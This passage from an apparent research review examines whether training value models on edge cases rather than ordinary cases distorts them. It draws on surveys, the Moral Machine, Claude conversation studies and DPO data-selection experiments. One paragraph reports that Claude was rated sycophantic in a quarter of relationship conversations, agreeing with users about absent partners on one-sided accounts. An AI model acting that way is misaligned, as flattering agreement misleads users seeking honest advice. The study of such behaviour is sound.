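Forum posts are a good substitute for conversations with an AI system only if people bring similar problems to both. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 with Claude, the AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They classed 44% as subjective, meaning that Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. The values Claude expressed most often in these were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Values with more moral content tended to appear in conversations on particular topics, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice.

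Open disagreement about values was rare. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of subjective conversations (about 1.3% of all conversations), typically when the user wanted harmful or explicit material, and supported them in about 43% of subjective conversations. These figures measure conflicts between the user and Claude, not how often users were torn between their own values. Claude models also did the labelling, and Huang and colleagues note that these models may be predisposed to find helpfulness.

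A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), counted requests for guidance directly. In roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Ethics had its own category, which was not among the four largest.

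Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, estimated how often requests for personal advice involve a conflict of values. They took 10,000 opening messages in English from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4o-mini classify them. Only 92 were requests for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict. That is a quarter of the advice requests (95% interval 17% to 35%), but about one in 435 of all messages.

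Together, the two studies suggest a wide range for the share of conversations that involve a conflict between values. If a quarter of the guidance requests to Claude also involved a conflict, the share would be about 1.5%, more than six times the WildChat figure. The difference may come partly from the definitions of advice and partly from the users. Anthropic observed in a 2026 account of a pilot programme for outside researchers that WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude does. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider their estimate conservative because they counted only conflicts visible in the first message of an advice request. But their method could also overcount, because it recorded a conflict whenever two central values came from different parts of a standard map of human values. A request can involve both ambition and family without setting them against each other.

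Moral questions can also arise in tasks where nobody asks for advice. In the pilot programme, a Stanford group found that over half of the Claude conversations it studied involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. A manager who wants help writing a dismissal letter hasn't asked a moral question, but how honest and kind to make the letter is a moral choice. Most such choices are probably easy, and a count of dilemmas leaves them out.

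### How sacrificial dilemmas differ

A sacrificial dilemma usually involves strangers, two options and certain death for someone. The people in forum posts mostly know each other and have to keep living or working together. An Australian National University summary of a study of 100,000 Reddit threads gives in-laws misbehaving at a wedding as a typical problem. Someone with that problem has several options, such as apologising to the in-laws or seating them elsewhere next time.

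The ordinary questions people ask an AI system can be as serious as a trolley problem. Anthropic's researchers found people asking Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration and debt, sometimes because they couldn't afford a professional. Much of the difficulty in answering such questions, though, is finding out what is true and what would help.

Ordinary cases also involve disputed facts. A trolley problem includes the fact that five people will die, whereas someone asking about a quarrel gives only one side of it. The researchers rated 25% of Claude's relationship conversations as sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. In some, Claude agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong based only on the user's account. A value model that had learned exactly how people weigh honesty against loyalty would still need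 to determine whether the partner had lied.

Researchers who write everyday scenarios remove some of these differences but still present a dilemma. Singer, Kreuzpointner and colleagues (2019), in *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations*, developed 40 short scenarios with 200 volunteers in Germany, most of them students. In one, a cashier gives back €4 in change instead of €2. In another, a friend who feels unwell wants to meet during the World Cup final. They chose the 40 from an initial 60, partly by how often participants picked the unselfish option. Such selection usually removes questions that nearly everyone answers alike. They also excluded conflicts about authority and sanctity, the subjects of 10.8% of the events Hofmann and colleagues recorded.

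Collections written for AI research can be even more selective. To test their methods, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and both sides are comparably defensible. Every scenario therefore contains a conflict, compared with 0.23% of the WildChat messages. The scenarios suit the study's purpose of adapting advice to users with different priorities, but they are not a sample of what users ask.

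### Which cases to count

The choice of target distribution can determine whether edge cases seem to help or to harm. Suppose a value model trained on edge cases mispredicts 4% of judgments where there is no conflict of values and 25% where there is one. A model trained on the same number of ordinary questions mispredicts 2% and 35%. If p is the share of cases with a conflict, then

distortion = 0.02 × (1 − p) − 0.10 × p

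This is zero when p is one sixth. With the same models and people, the edge cases reduce the error by one percentage point if the target is requests for personal advice, where p is 25%, but increase it by two points if the target is all requests, where p is 0.23%.

Neither target is obviously right. Advice requests leave out the moral choices inside ordinary tasks, while most of the other WildChat messages may involve no moral choice. The best target is probably every request where one choice could be morally better than another, but none of these studies counts those requests.

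It may also be wrong to weight cases by how often they occur. If a mistake about a conflict does ten times as much damage as a mistake about an easy case, the break-even share in the example falls from one sixth to about 2%. Someone who cares most about preventing serious mistakes could then reasonably train on cases that rarely occur. That choice depends on what the system is for, and a larger sample of conversations would not settle it.

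The values a model is meant to learn can also change once people use the system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations, some of more than 200 exchanges, in which users repeatedly asked an AI whether their spending, dating or substance use was acceptable. Many adopted its moral language and standards as their own. A value model fitted to such users' later judgments would partly learn what an AI system had taught them.

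## Surveys of people: how the choice of questions changes the estimated values

Once a team has chosen a target distribution, it can test for distortion directly. It would ask the same people about equal numbers of edge cases and ordinary cases, fit a model to each set of answers, and compare how well the two models predicted those people's answers to new ordinary cases. Nobody seems to have published such a test for moral judgments. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that varied the mix of cases, the balance of the questions or the available answers, and from surveys that repeated the same hard questions.

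By a rough calculation, the full test would need only 50 to 100 people to detect a distortion of three percentage points, if each answered 30 edge cases, 30 ordinary questions and 30 ordinary test questions. That is 90 questions per person, and some volunteers in the kidney surveys answered 600. Finding realistic cases would be harder, because those surveys drew most of their patients from random combinations of features. Their data could still support a partial test. A researcher could fit one model to the pairs that were nearly tied for each respondent and another to the same number of random pairs, then compare the two. This would show the effect of near-ties, but not of rare, artificial or extreme cases.

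### Random profiles and realistic ones

Political scientists and market researchers often use *conjoint* surveys, in which respondents choose between profiles that differ in several features at once. The kidney questions have this form. Analysts usually report how much each feature changes a profile's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out that this average effect depends on how common each combination of the other features is. In their review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, 88% of the conjoint studies made every combination equally likely.

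For an invented example, suppose that being a woman raises a candidate's chances by 8 points if she wants to cut military spending and lowers them by 8 points if she doesn't. If half the profiles favour cuts, the average effect is zero. If 85% do, it is 5.6 points. In general,

average effect in use − average effect in the survey = sum over kinds of profile of [effect within that kind × (share in use − share in the survey)]

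The difference disappears if the survey has the right mix of profiles, or if the feature has the same effect in every kind of profile. The second condition is the additivity that Kagan questioned.

To test how much the mix of profiles matters, de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed a survey by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates for Congress or the presidency. The profiles had 13 features, including gender, party and position on abortion. Because every combination was equally likely, two thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral on abortion or pro-choice. Among 296 real Republican legislators, two were neutral and one was pro-choice. De la Cuesta's team re-estimated the effect of being a woman for profiles that resembled the members of the 115th Congress.

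| Office and mix of profiles | Effect of being a woman on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Congress, all combinations equally likely | −0.09 (−1.71 to 1.48) |
| Congress, profiles like real Democrats | +5.69 (4.13 to 7.25) |
| Congress, profiles like real Republicans | −1.98 (−3.54 to −0.42) |
| President, all combinations equally likely | −2.42 (−3.96 to −0.88) |

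The original survey had suggested that voters are indifferent to the gender of candidates for Congress. The re-estimates suggest that women have an advantage as Democrats and a smaller disadvantage as Republicans, which roughly cancel out in the artificial mix of profiles. For presidential candidates, the realistic and artificial profiles differed just as much, but the estimated effect of gender was much the same with either, because gender interacted little with the other features.

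The two realistic rows are less certain than their intervals suggest, because respondents never saw the realistic profiles. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with every two-way interaction to the original answers, then used it to simulate surveys with realistic profiles. The intervals show how precise such a survey would be if the model were right. When the researchers estimated the effects from the original answers instead, the intervals were much wider. For both offices together, for example, the effect with Democratic profiles was 2.84 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 5.87. There is good evidence that the mix of profiles can change the estimate, but the size of the change is less certain.

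This is covariate shift combined with a misspecified model. If a value model without interaction terms were fitted to the artificial profiles for Congress, it would give gender almost no weight and underestimate support for women who resemble real Democrats. It would still usually predict the right choice, because a shift of about six points changes the predicted winner only when the two candidates are nearly tied.

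Adding the most obvious interaction, between gender and party, would not have been enough, because it accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between the artificial and Democratic profiles. The candidates' positions on military spending accounted for about 1.6 points, and several other features made small contributions. A team eliciting moral preferences would have the same problem if it tried to guess which two or three interactions mattered.

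De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing survey profiles from the target distribution in the first place. If researchers know how common each feature is but not which features occur together, they can draw each feature separately at its real frequency. This works if there are no three-way interactions between features, and in the candidate survey, adding the most plausible ones barely changed the results. Kidney researchers could do the same with transplant records, though these are more likely to include waiting times than the number of elderly relatives a patient looks after.

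The amount of information in a profile also changes the estimates. In a survey by Peterson, which de la Cuesta and colleagues also reanalysed, each profile gave the candidate's party and a random selection of other facts. Belonging to the respondent's own party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 percentage points when each other fact had a 20% chance of appearing, and by about 38 points when each had an 80% chance. Most of the difference came from showing the candidate's positions on abortion and government spending, which suggests that respondents guess these positions from the party when they aren't shown. Respondents may fill in missing facts in a sparse moral dilemma in the same way. A value model would then attribute the effect of the guessed facts to the feature that prompted the guess, and would give that feature too much weight in ordinary cases where the facts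 are known.

### When a design algorithm picks the cases

The candidate survey started with random questions. Health economists ask people to choose between states of health, such as living with severe pain or being unable to walk, to estimate how bad each state is. They have compared questions that a computer chose for statistical efficiency (the precision of the estimates for a given number of answers) with questions that also had to cover the whole range of cases.

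*Severity-Stratified Discrete Choice Experiment Designs for Health State Evaluations* (2019) reports an experiment with about 3,000 respondents and three types of question: the standard comparison of health states, a version involving death, and a version involving length of life. For each type, the researchers randomly assigned some respondents to a conventional efficient design and others to a design whose health states spanned the range from mild to severe.

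In the questions about length of life, the efficient design selected a skewed set of health states. The fitted model then underestimated how often people would choose bad states and overestimated how much time they would trade to avoid them, so its estimated values for those states were too low. For the other two types of question, the choice of design had only a limited effect.

This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a comparison between separate surveys, because respondents were randomly assigned to questions. The study also used questions that an algorithm picked for their informativeness, as in active learning, although the algorithm didn't adapt them to each respondent. But the judgment that the efficient design was the biased one assumes that the stratified design was better. The researchers compared the two sets of estimates with each other, and did not report how well either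 predicted choices between the health states that patients usually have.

*Improving valuation sampling of EQ-5D health states* deals with that target more directly. The EQ-5D is a short questionnaire that describes a patient's health. Researchers ask people to value a small number of its possible states and estimate the rest from their answers. The paper argues that surveys should favour the states patients report most often, so that analysts extrapolate for as few patients as possible. It also discusses the need to cover the whole range of severity. These aims can conflict. If most patients report mild problems, a survey that chose states only by frequency would include few severe ones, and analysts would have little data for estimating how bad severe states are.

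### Finely balanced questions

In some adaptive consumer surveys, a program keeps asking respondents to compare options that they seem to value almost equally. Hauser and Toubia showed in simulations that these questions inflate the estimated values when respondents rate how strongly they prefer one option. They also examined real answers about laptop bags. 88 randomly assigned respondents answered a fixed set of questions, and another 80 answered questions that a program had chosen to be nearly balanced.

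The estimated weights were about 40% larger on average with the adaptive questions. They grew by very different proportions, which changed the trade-offs between features. The estimated value of a handle rose from $15.54 with the fixed questions to $27.91 with the adaptive ones, so a manufacturer considering a $20 handle would have reached opposite conclusions from the two sets of questions. The estimated value of the bag's size rose from $4.04 to $19.20, while that of a logo fell from $13.49 to $9.26.

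These differences are far larger than the bias of 11% to 18% in the simulation, and much of the excess is probably due to chance. The groups were small and contained different people, whose tastes may have differed. Hauser and Toubia regard the comparison as only suggestive. There is no record of what the respondents later bought, so it isn't clear which set of estimates was closer to the truth.

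Hauser and Toubia found that the estimated error in people's answers in the laptop data was 16% larger for the adaptive questions (p < 0.01), although some researchers had hoped that close comparisons would make people think harder and answer more accurately. Closely balanced questions may still be worth asking when respondents choose an option instead of giving ratings, since balance can make choice questions more efficient, apparently without the bias that affects ratings. Most moral surveys ask for choices, so noise in people's answers is a more relevant concern for them than this bias.

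Difficult questions may also change how people decide. In a survey about end-of-life care, 525 respondents answered two sets of questions. The first set was as statistically efficient as possible and used only the best and worst level of each feature, such as the cheapest and most expensive care plan. The second set was less efficient, included intermediate levels, and required fewer trade-offs. In the first set, 60% of respondents chose according to a single feature in all eight questions, and most of them always picked the cheapest plan. A third of these single-feature respondents, or 20% of the sample, broke their rule at least once in the four questions of the second set.

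The researchers concluded that some people simplify when a question demands too many trade-offs at once. Because of this concept shift, a value model fitted only to their answers in the efficient set would be wrong about easier decisions, in which they also consider other things.

However, a fixed set of weights could produce the same pattern. Suppose the cheapest plan is worth 10 points more to a respondent than the most expensive one, and all the other features together are worth at most 8. She will always choose the cheapest plan in the efficient set. If the price gap shrinks to 3 points in the second set, she can choose a more expensive plan for its other features, even though her values and her way of deciding haven't changed. In that case, researchers could learn little about her other weights from the efficient questions because the price gap was so large. Some apparent departures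 from a rule may also have been mistakes. This survey comes closest to the direct test because the same people answered both kinds of question, but the researchers did not score two fitted models on a separate set of ordinary decisions.

### The same kidney questions on different days

Researchers can estimate how noisy answers to hard questions are by asking the same people the same questions again. Boerstler and colleagues scheduled ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 kidney allocation questions in each. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and features in different positions to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which had more complicated patient profiles. Participants changed their answers to the controversial repeated questions roughly 10% to 18% of the time, compared with about 1% or less for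 the uncontroversial ones.

The second study's repeated questions show the contrast:

| Main trade-off | Most common choice across the group | How often people gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years gained and two dependents, against 5 years and none | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 20 years gained and one dependent, against 10 years and none | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Seven years of waiting, against one year | 99.5% | 99.4% |
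| 25 years gained and two dependents, against 20 years, one dependent and a longer wait | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| 20 years gained, against 10 years, one dependent and a longer wait | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| 10 years gained and two dependents, against 5 years, none and a longer wait | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Averages hide a lot of variation between people. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six questions, while the least consistent gave each answer about half the time on some of the hard ones. On the question that split the group almost evenly, most people still had a usual answer, so the split came mainly from disagreement between people. Such a question is therefore more useful for modeling one person's values than for modeling the group's average view.

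Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On all three hard questions, people took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. For the question with the most even split, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and usual ones took 9.1. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either. The patients differed in all five features in the three hard questions, but also in the question that looked easiest, which set 20 years and two dependents against 5 years and none.

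A better explanation is how close the choice was for the person making it. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the hard questions, people with larger gaps were more consistent (r = 0.43, p < 0.01). The logistic rule predicts this pattern. Under this rule, someone who chooses A 86% of the time has a score gap of about 1.8, and someone who chooses A 99% of the time has a gap of about 4.6. Inconsistency near ties would therefore count against the rule only if people were less consistent than their score gaps implied, which the correlation does not test.

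Inconsistent answers still make a fitted model less reliable. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two linear models of the same person disagreed on about 17% of pairs. Limited data explain much of this, since models of a simulated respondent who always followed the same rules disagreed on about 11%. The remaining six or seven points roughly estimate how much people's inconsistency added. Models of two different people disagreed on about 22% of pairs, even though these models used answers from all the sessions and so had less random error.

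A single session of 60 questions can therefore give a rather unstable estimate of someone's values. But the 17% applies to the whole grid of possible patients, and the models would disagree less on a real waiting list if it contained fewer close decisions.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with a larger group and patients described by eight features. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The researchers varied the level of conflict in the repeated questions. In the simplest questions, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the most complex, four favoured each.

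Participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when they personally found the question difficult. People whose choices depended on more features were also less consistent. Some participants appeared to use fewer features over time, while others varied with no clear direction. Collecting more answers would average out the variation with no clear direction. For someone who had started using fewer features, it would mix two ways of deciding, and a team would have to choose which one the model should follow. Keswani and colleagues argue that this choice is partly a moral one, since a change may reflect either careful thought or fatigue.

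Models of the least stable participants had error rates 5% to 16% higher than models of stable participants. This doesn't show that instability distorted the fitted weights. Someone who departs from their usual answer 15% of the time is hard to predict even with perfect weights, because the answers used to test the model are as inconsistent as those used to fit it. Testing the models on ordinary cases would help separate errors caused by distorted weights from errors caused by inconsistent answers. If people answer easy questions consistently, errors on those questions would come mostly from the model.

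Neither kidney survey compares learning from edge cases with learning from ordinary ones, but both support the concern that an active learning program will often choose the questions people answer least consistently. A designer who relies on such questions should account for inconsistent answers in the model and repeat some of the questions, although each repeat takes the place of a question about a new case.

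### An answer the questionnaire leaves out

A dilemma can also mislead by offering too few options. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents had to choose between two groups, which could differ in features such as size and the members' age, gender and social status. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the choices.

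In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how people's answers change when they can refuse to discriminate. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two questionnaires. One offered a choice such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men, and the other added the option of treating both groups equally. 87.7% of people chose to save women when they had to pick a side, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option.

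These results are compatible if people use gender only to break a tie. A respondent may think that men's and women's lives matter equally and still save the woman when required to choose. The logistic rule would turn an 87.7% majority into a weight of about 2 in favour of women. A model with that weight would also save a woman when other considerations favoured the man by 1.5, although respondents never said that gender should outweigh anything. The Moral Machine varied several features at once and found only a weak preference for saving women, as we would expect if gender were mainly a tie-breaker.

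In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the wording made equal treatment too attractive, because the two unequal options mentioned killing and the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They note that the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people obeying the law.

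Awad and colleagues also had data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set after judging 13 crashes. There was one slider for each feature, and the midpoint meant that the feature should make no difference. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, although those users' earlier choices had favoured people of high status. Most slider users favoured the young, which conflicts with Bigman and Gray's first study, where about 80% of respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

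Neither method gives a neutral measurement. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's own crash decisions, which may have anchored the final settings, and the users who reached the slider page had chosen to explain their decisions further. Bigman and Gray's samples were closer to representative, but their questions covered one feature at a time, so people never had to weigh one against another. The safest conclusion is that forced choices can make a feature such as social status look more acceptable as a basis for decisions than people think it is, though the evidence on age is less clear.

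The same problem could affect kidney surveys, since a hospital could settle a close case by lottery. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports that people express indecision when a questionnaire allows it, for example by offering a coin flip. It also reports that 17.31% of answers to 14 forced kidney choices went against the majority. Some of those answers may have come from people who would have preferred the coin flip. A value model can't distinguish those people from people with a firm minority view unless the questionnaire records indecision separately.

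### Edge cases and open questions

Every survey so far asked for verdicts on cases, but people can also describe their values in their own words. An open question about when stealing food is acceptable lets a respondent mention poverty, alternatives or the effect on a shopkeeper before seeing a strange example. An edge case may bring out an exception the respondent would not have thought of, but it may also make that exception seem more important than it is.

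Li and colleagues used both edge cases and open questions when they had a language model interview people. They concluded that this method sometimes predicted people's judgments more accurately, and took less effort, than having people label examples or write their own instructions. It also sometimes did better than conventional active learning. These results are for the interviews as a whole, so they aren't evidence that edge cases work better than open questions. Li and colleagues suggest that future interviewers could choose questions using an explicit measure of uncertainty, as active learning does.

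## Language-model experiments: training on difficult or uncertain comparisons

Developers of language models also use people's choices between options as training data, and must decide which comparisons to include. They can train the same model several times on different selections of examples and test every version on the same cases, so some of their experiments come closer than the surveys to testing for distortion. These experiments show how the selection of examples affects learning, but most measure general helpfulness or factual accuracy rather than moral judgment, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to moral values.

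### Early results with robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. A neural network learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and the robot or program learned to behave in ways that the network scored highly. The team trained several of these networks on different samples of the answers, then asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. Performance on some tasks improved when the team chose pairs at random instead. Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule a crude approximation and suggest that it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the information.

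The timing of the questions could matter a great deal. In one variant, the team asked all the questions before the programs had learned to play. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a program that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on indefinitely. The early clips had shown unskilled play, and the network predicted poorly in the situations a better player reaches. A system that acts on learned values can therefore change its own target distribution, and questions that were representative at first may stop being so.

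*LEMUR* (2026), which describes a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, includes a similar comparison. Asking about the most uncertain clips worked modestly better than asking random questions, which achieved most of the possible performance. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more than which clips it showed.

### Questions written to trip up a model

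In *adversarial data collection*, people try to write examples that a model will get wrong. Researchers hope that training on these examples will make models rely less on superficial patterns. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Crowd workers read short passages from Wikipedia and wrote five questions about each. Some wrote ordinary questions, while others earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that a language model answered wrongly.

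The team then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each kind. The table shows the results for the language model RoBERTa after training on about 11,300 questions. The adversarial writers had been trying to trip up a different model, BERT. The last column is a simple average over 12 existing collections of questions.

| Training questions | Exact answers on questions that had tripped up BERT | On ordinary questions | On 12 outside collections |
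|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that tripped up BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| Random selection from the adversarial writers | 48.0% | 72.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 74.4% | 43.9% |

This experiment resembles a test for distortion, although it concerns facts, not values. The loss on ordinary questions was 6.5 percentage points after training on the successful trick questions and 1.9 points after training on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions. Most of the harm therefore came from keeping only the questions that had worked. Training on trick questions did improve performance on other trick questions and on DROP, a collection that other researchers had built adversarially. RoBERTa scored 24.4% on DROP after training on ordinary questions and 34.1% after training on the successful trick questions.

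Searching for questions that BERT answered wrongly changed the mix of questions. In test sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those BERT got wrong. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had little reason to ask for them. A model trained on the questions BERT got wrong then had less practice at this common, easy task. Someone who writes moral questions to expose a value model's mistakes could leave out ordinary cases in the same way.

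Adding ordinary questions to the training data helped only on test questions that resembled them. Kaushik and colleagues combined each set with 23,100 questions from an existing collection. RoBERTa then scored about 73% on that collection, whichever set it had also trained on. On the crowd workers' ordinary questions, it scored 58.3% after training with the successful trick questions and 75.0% after training with the ordinary ones. Similarly, adding everyday dilemmas from one forum might do little to protect a value model's predictions about other everyday situations.

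### Direct preference optimization

The later experiments mostly use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers marked better and worse, without a separate value model. For each pair, the program calculates a gap:

g = β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))]

Here p(better) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the better answer, and p₀(better) is the probability under a fixed copy from before the training. The constant β controls how strongly the training holds the model to that copy. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

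loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−g)))

The expression inside the logarithm is the logistic rule from the kidney example, with g as the difference in score. A gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability that the answer marked better is the better one, gives a loss of 0.11. A gap of zero gives 0.69, and a gap of −2.2, where the answer marked worse has the higher score, gives 2.3. Training increases the gap by making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the fixed copy.

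### Leaving out the difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that difficult preference pairs can make direct preference optimization (DPO) less effective. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and calculated its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. Models tended to take longer to learn pairs with higher losses, with correlations of about 0.93.

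Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Removing the difficult half of the data raised the Mistral model's win rate on a standard set of requests from 12.5% to 28.9%, and the Llama model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Some of the improvement came from longer answers, which judges tend to favour, but the gains were still 12.0 and 6.7 percentage points after a correction for length. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easiest to hardest, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult pairs.

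Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on a different dataset and found that the best share of the data to keep was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. This resembles misspecification, because a small model may be unable to represent the distinctions that difficult pairs depend on. By a rough extrapolation, a model with about 70 billion parameters could use all the data, but three models trained on one dataset are weak evidence for this.

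They also tested other explanations for the decline. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent it, though this should have helped if most of the difficult pairs were mislabelled. Correcting only the labels that a separate scoring model flagged as wrong raised the Mistral model's win rate from 12.5% to just 13.1%. Mixing random pairs into every batch did not help, though it should have if the problem were a sudden shift from one kind of pair to another. Changing the learning rate made no difference.

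These tests count against label errors and a simple distribution shift as the main cause, but they don't rule out either for the most extreme pairs. For example, if a quarter of the hardest 40% were mislabelled, swapping all the labels would correct that quarter but make the other three quarters wrong. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues look at the three hardest pairs in one dataset and conclude that such pairs are probably either mislabelled, different from the rest of the data, or conceptually complex. In one pair, the request was to punctuate a short phrase. The answer marked worse did only that, while the one marked better also described the Alaskan coast. The easiest pairs, by contrast, favoured concise answers over rambling ones. Pairs of medium difficulty looked correctly labelled, but many required arithmetic or languages such as Japanese and Filipino.

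Leaving out difficult pairs also lowered scores on a test of school mathematics. The Mistral model scored 30.4% after DPO on all the data and 14.5% after DPO on the easier half. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical examples and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. On general requests, judges preferred the answers of the model trained on filtered data, so testing only those requests would not have revealed the drop in mathematics.

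### Selecting the difficult pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping only the most difficult 10% of comparisons, which is nearly the opposite approach. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different selections from four datasets. The table gives the model's win rates.

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All the data |
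|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, labelled by people | 16.7% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Skywork | 19.4% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 19.5% | 17.5% | 16.8% |
| RLHFlow | 19.4% | 18.1% | 17.9% |

The disagreement is about where the gaps come from, not the formula for difficulty. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the gap g, smallest first, while Gao and colleagues rank them by the loss, largest first. Since the loss always falls as the gap rises, both rules put any given set of gaps in the same order. Gao and colleagues calculate the gaps with copies of the model they intend to improve, trained on the other half of the same data. Qi and colleagues use a separate model that has already had preference training, so a pair is difficult if its label is hard to predict from what that model learned elsewhere.

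This difference may explain part of the disagreement, because a pair can be hard for a small model to learn but easy for a well-trained one, or the reverse. But Gao and colleagues found that largely the same pairs were difficult for models of different sizes, and Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different scoring models, so the source of the gaps is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

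Gao and colleagues ask whether adding difficult pairs to easy ones helps, while Qi and colleagues ask which tenth of the data works best on its own. Qi and colleagues report that their method beats Gao's, but they ran Gao's method on only 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues recommend using about half, and found that keeping too few pairs limits training to the simplest examples and makes the results worse.

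The gains in the table are also small. A random tenth did better than the full dataset in three of the four cases, so beating the full dataset is weak evidence that difficulty helped. The hardest tenth beat the random tenth by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. By a rough calculation for a test of about 800 requests, any one of these differences could easily be due to chance, though four in the same direction are less likely to be. A second task, in which Qi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to score answers, provides somewhat stronger evidence. On the Skywork data, the model scored 75.9% on a standard test when trained on the hardest tenth and 71.9% when trained on a random tenth. Picking the longest answers gave 73.0%, so length could account for about a quarter of the gain. If capacity were the main problem, difficult pairs should have reduced the accuracy of such a small model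 most, so this result counts against Gao and colleagues' explanation as a general rule.

One result from Qi and colleagues still supports the warning about the most extreme pairs. Training on the hardest 5% of SHP gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%. Too little data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a random 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback gave 70.2%. The hardest pairs may contain many bad labels, with more useful pairs just below them. Even if so, the two studies' results would still differ on how far down the ranking the useful pairs begin.

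### Difficult pairs are not necessarily near-ties

Qi and colleagues justify their method by arguing that a small gap means the two answers are nearly tied. That is true if every gap is positive, but they rank by signed value, so a pair with a gap of −3 comes before a pair with a gap of zero. If the scoring model gives the "wrong" answer the higher score in more than a tenth of the pairs, the selected tenth will consist entirely of such pairs.

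The kidney questions from Boerstler and colleagues illustrate how this would apply to moral data. Suppose a value model predicts the group's split exactly, so it gives 99.2% to the usual answer on the clearest question. For comparison, suppose we also add a question on which the group splits evenly.

| Answer | Probability under the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answer to the clear question | 99.2% | 0.01 |
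| Either answer to the tie | 50% | 0.69 |
| Unusual answer to the clear question | 0.8% | 4.83 |

The most difficult examples by this measure are dissenting answers to easy questions. Some would be mistakes, and others would come from people with uncommon values. Removing high-loss answers to clean the data could remove those people's views along with the mistakes, before removing any answers to closely balanced questions. A model trained only on high-loss answers would learn mostly from dissenting answers. We can't learn much from either study about the effect of asking people closely balanced moral questions.

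### Choosing pairs during training

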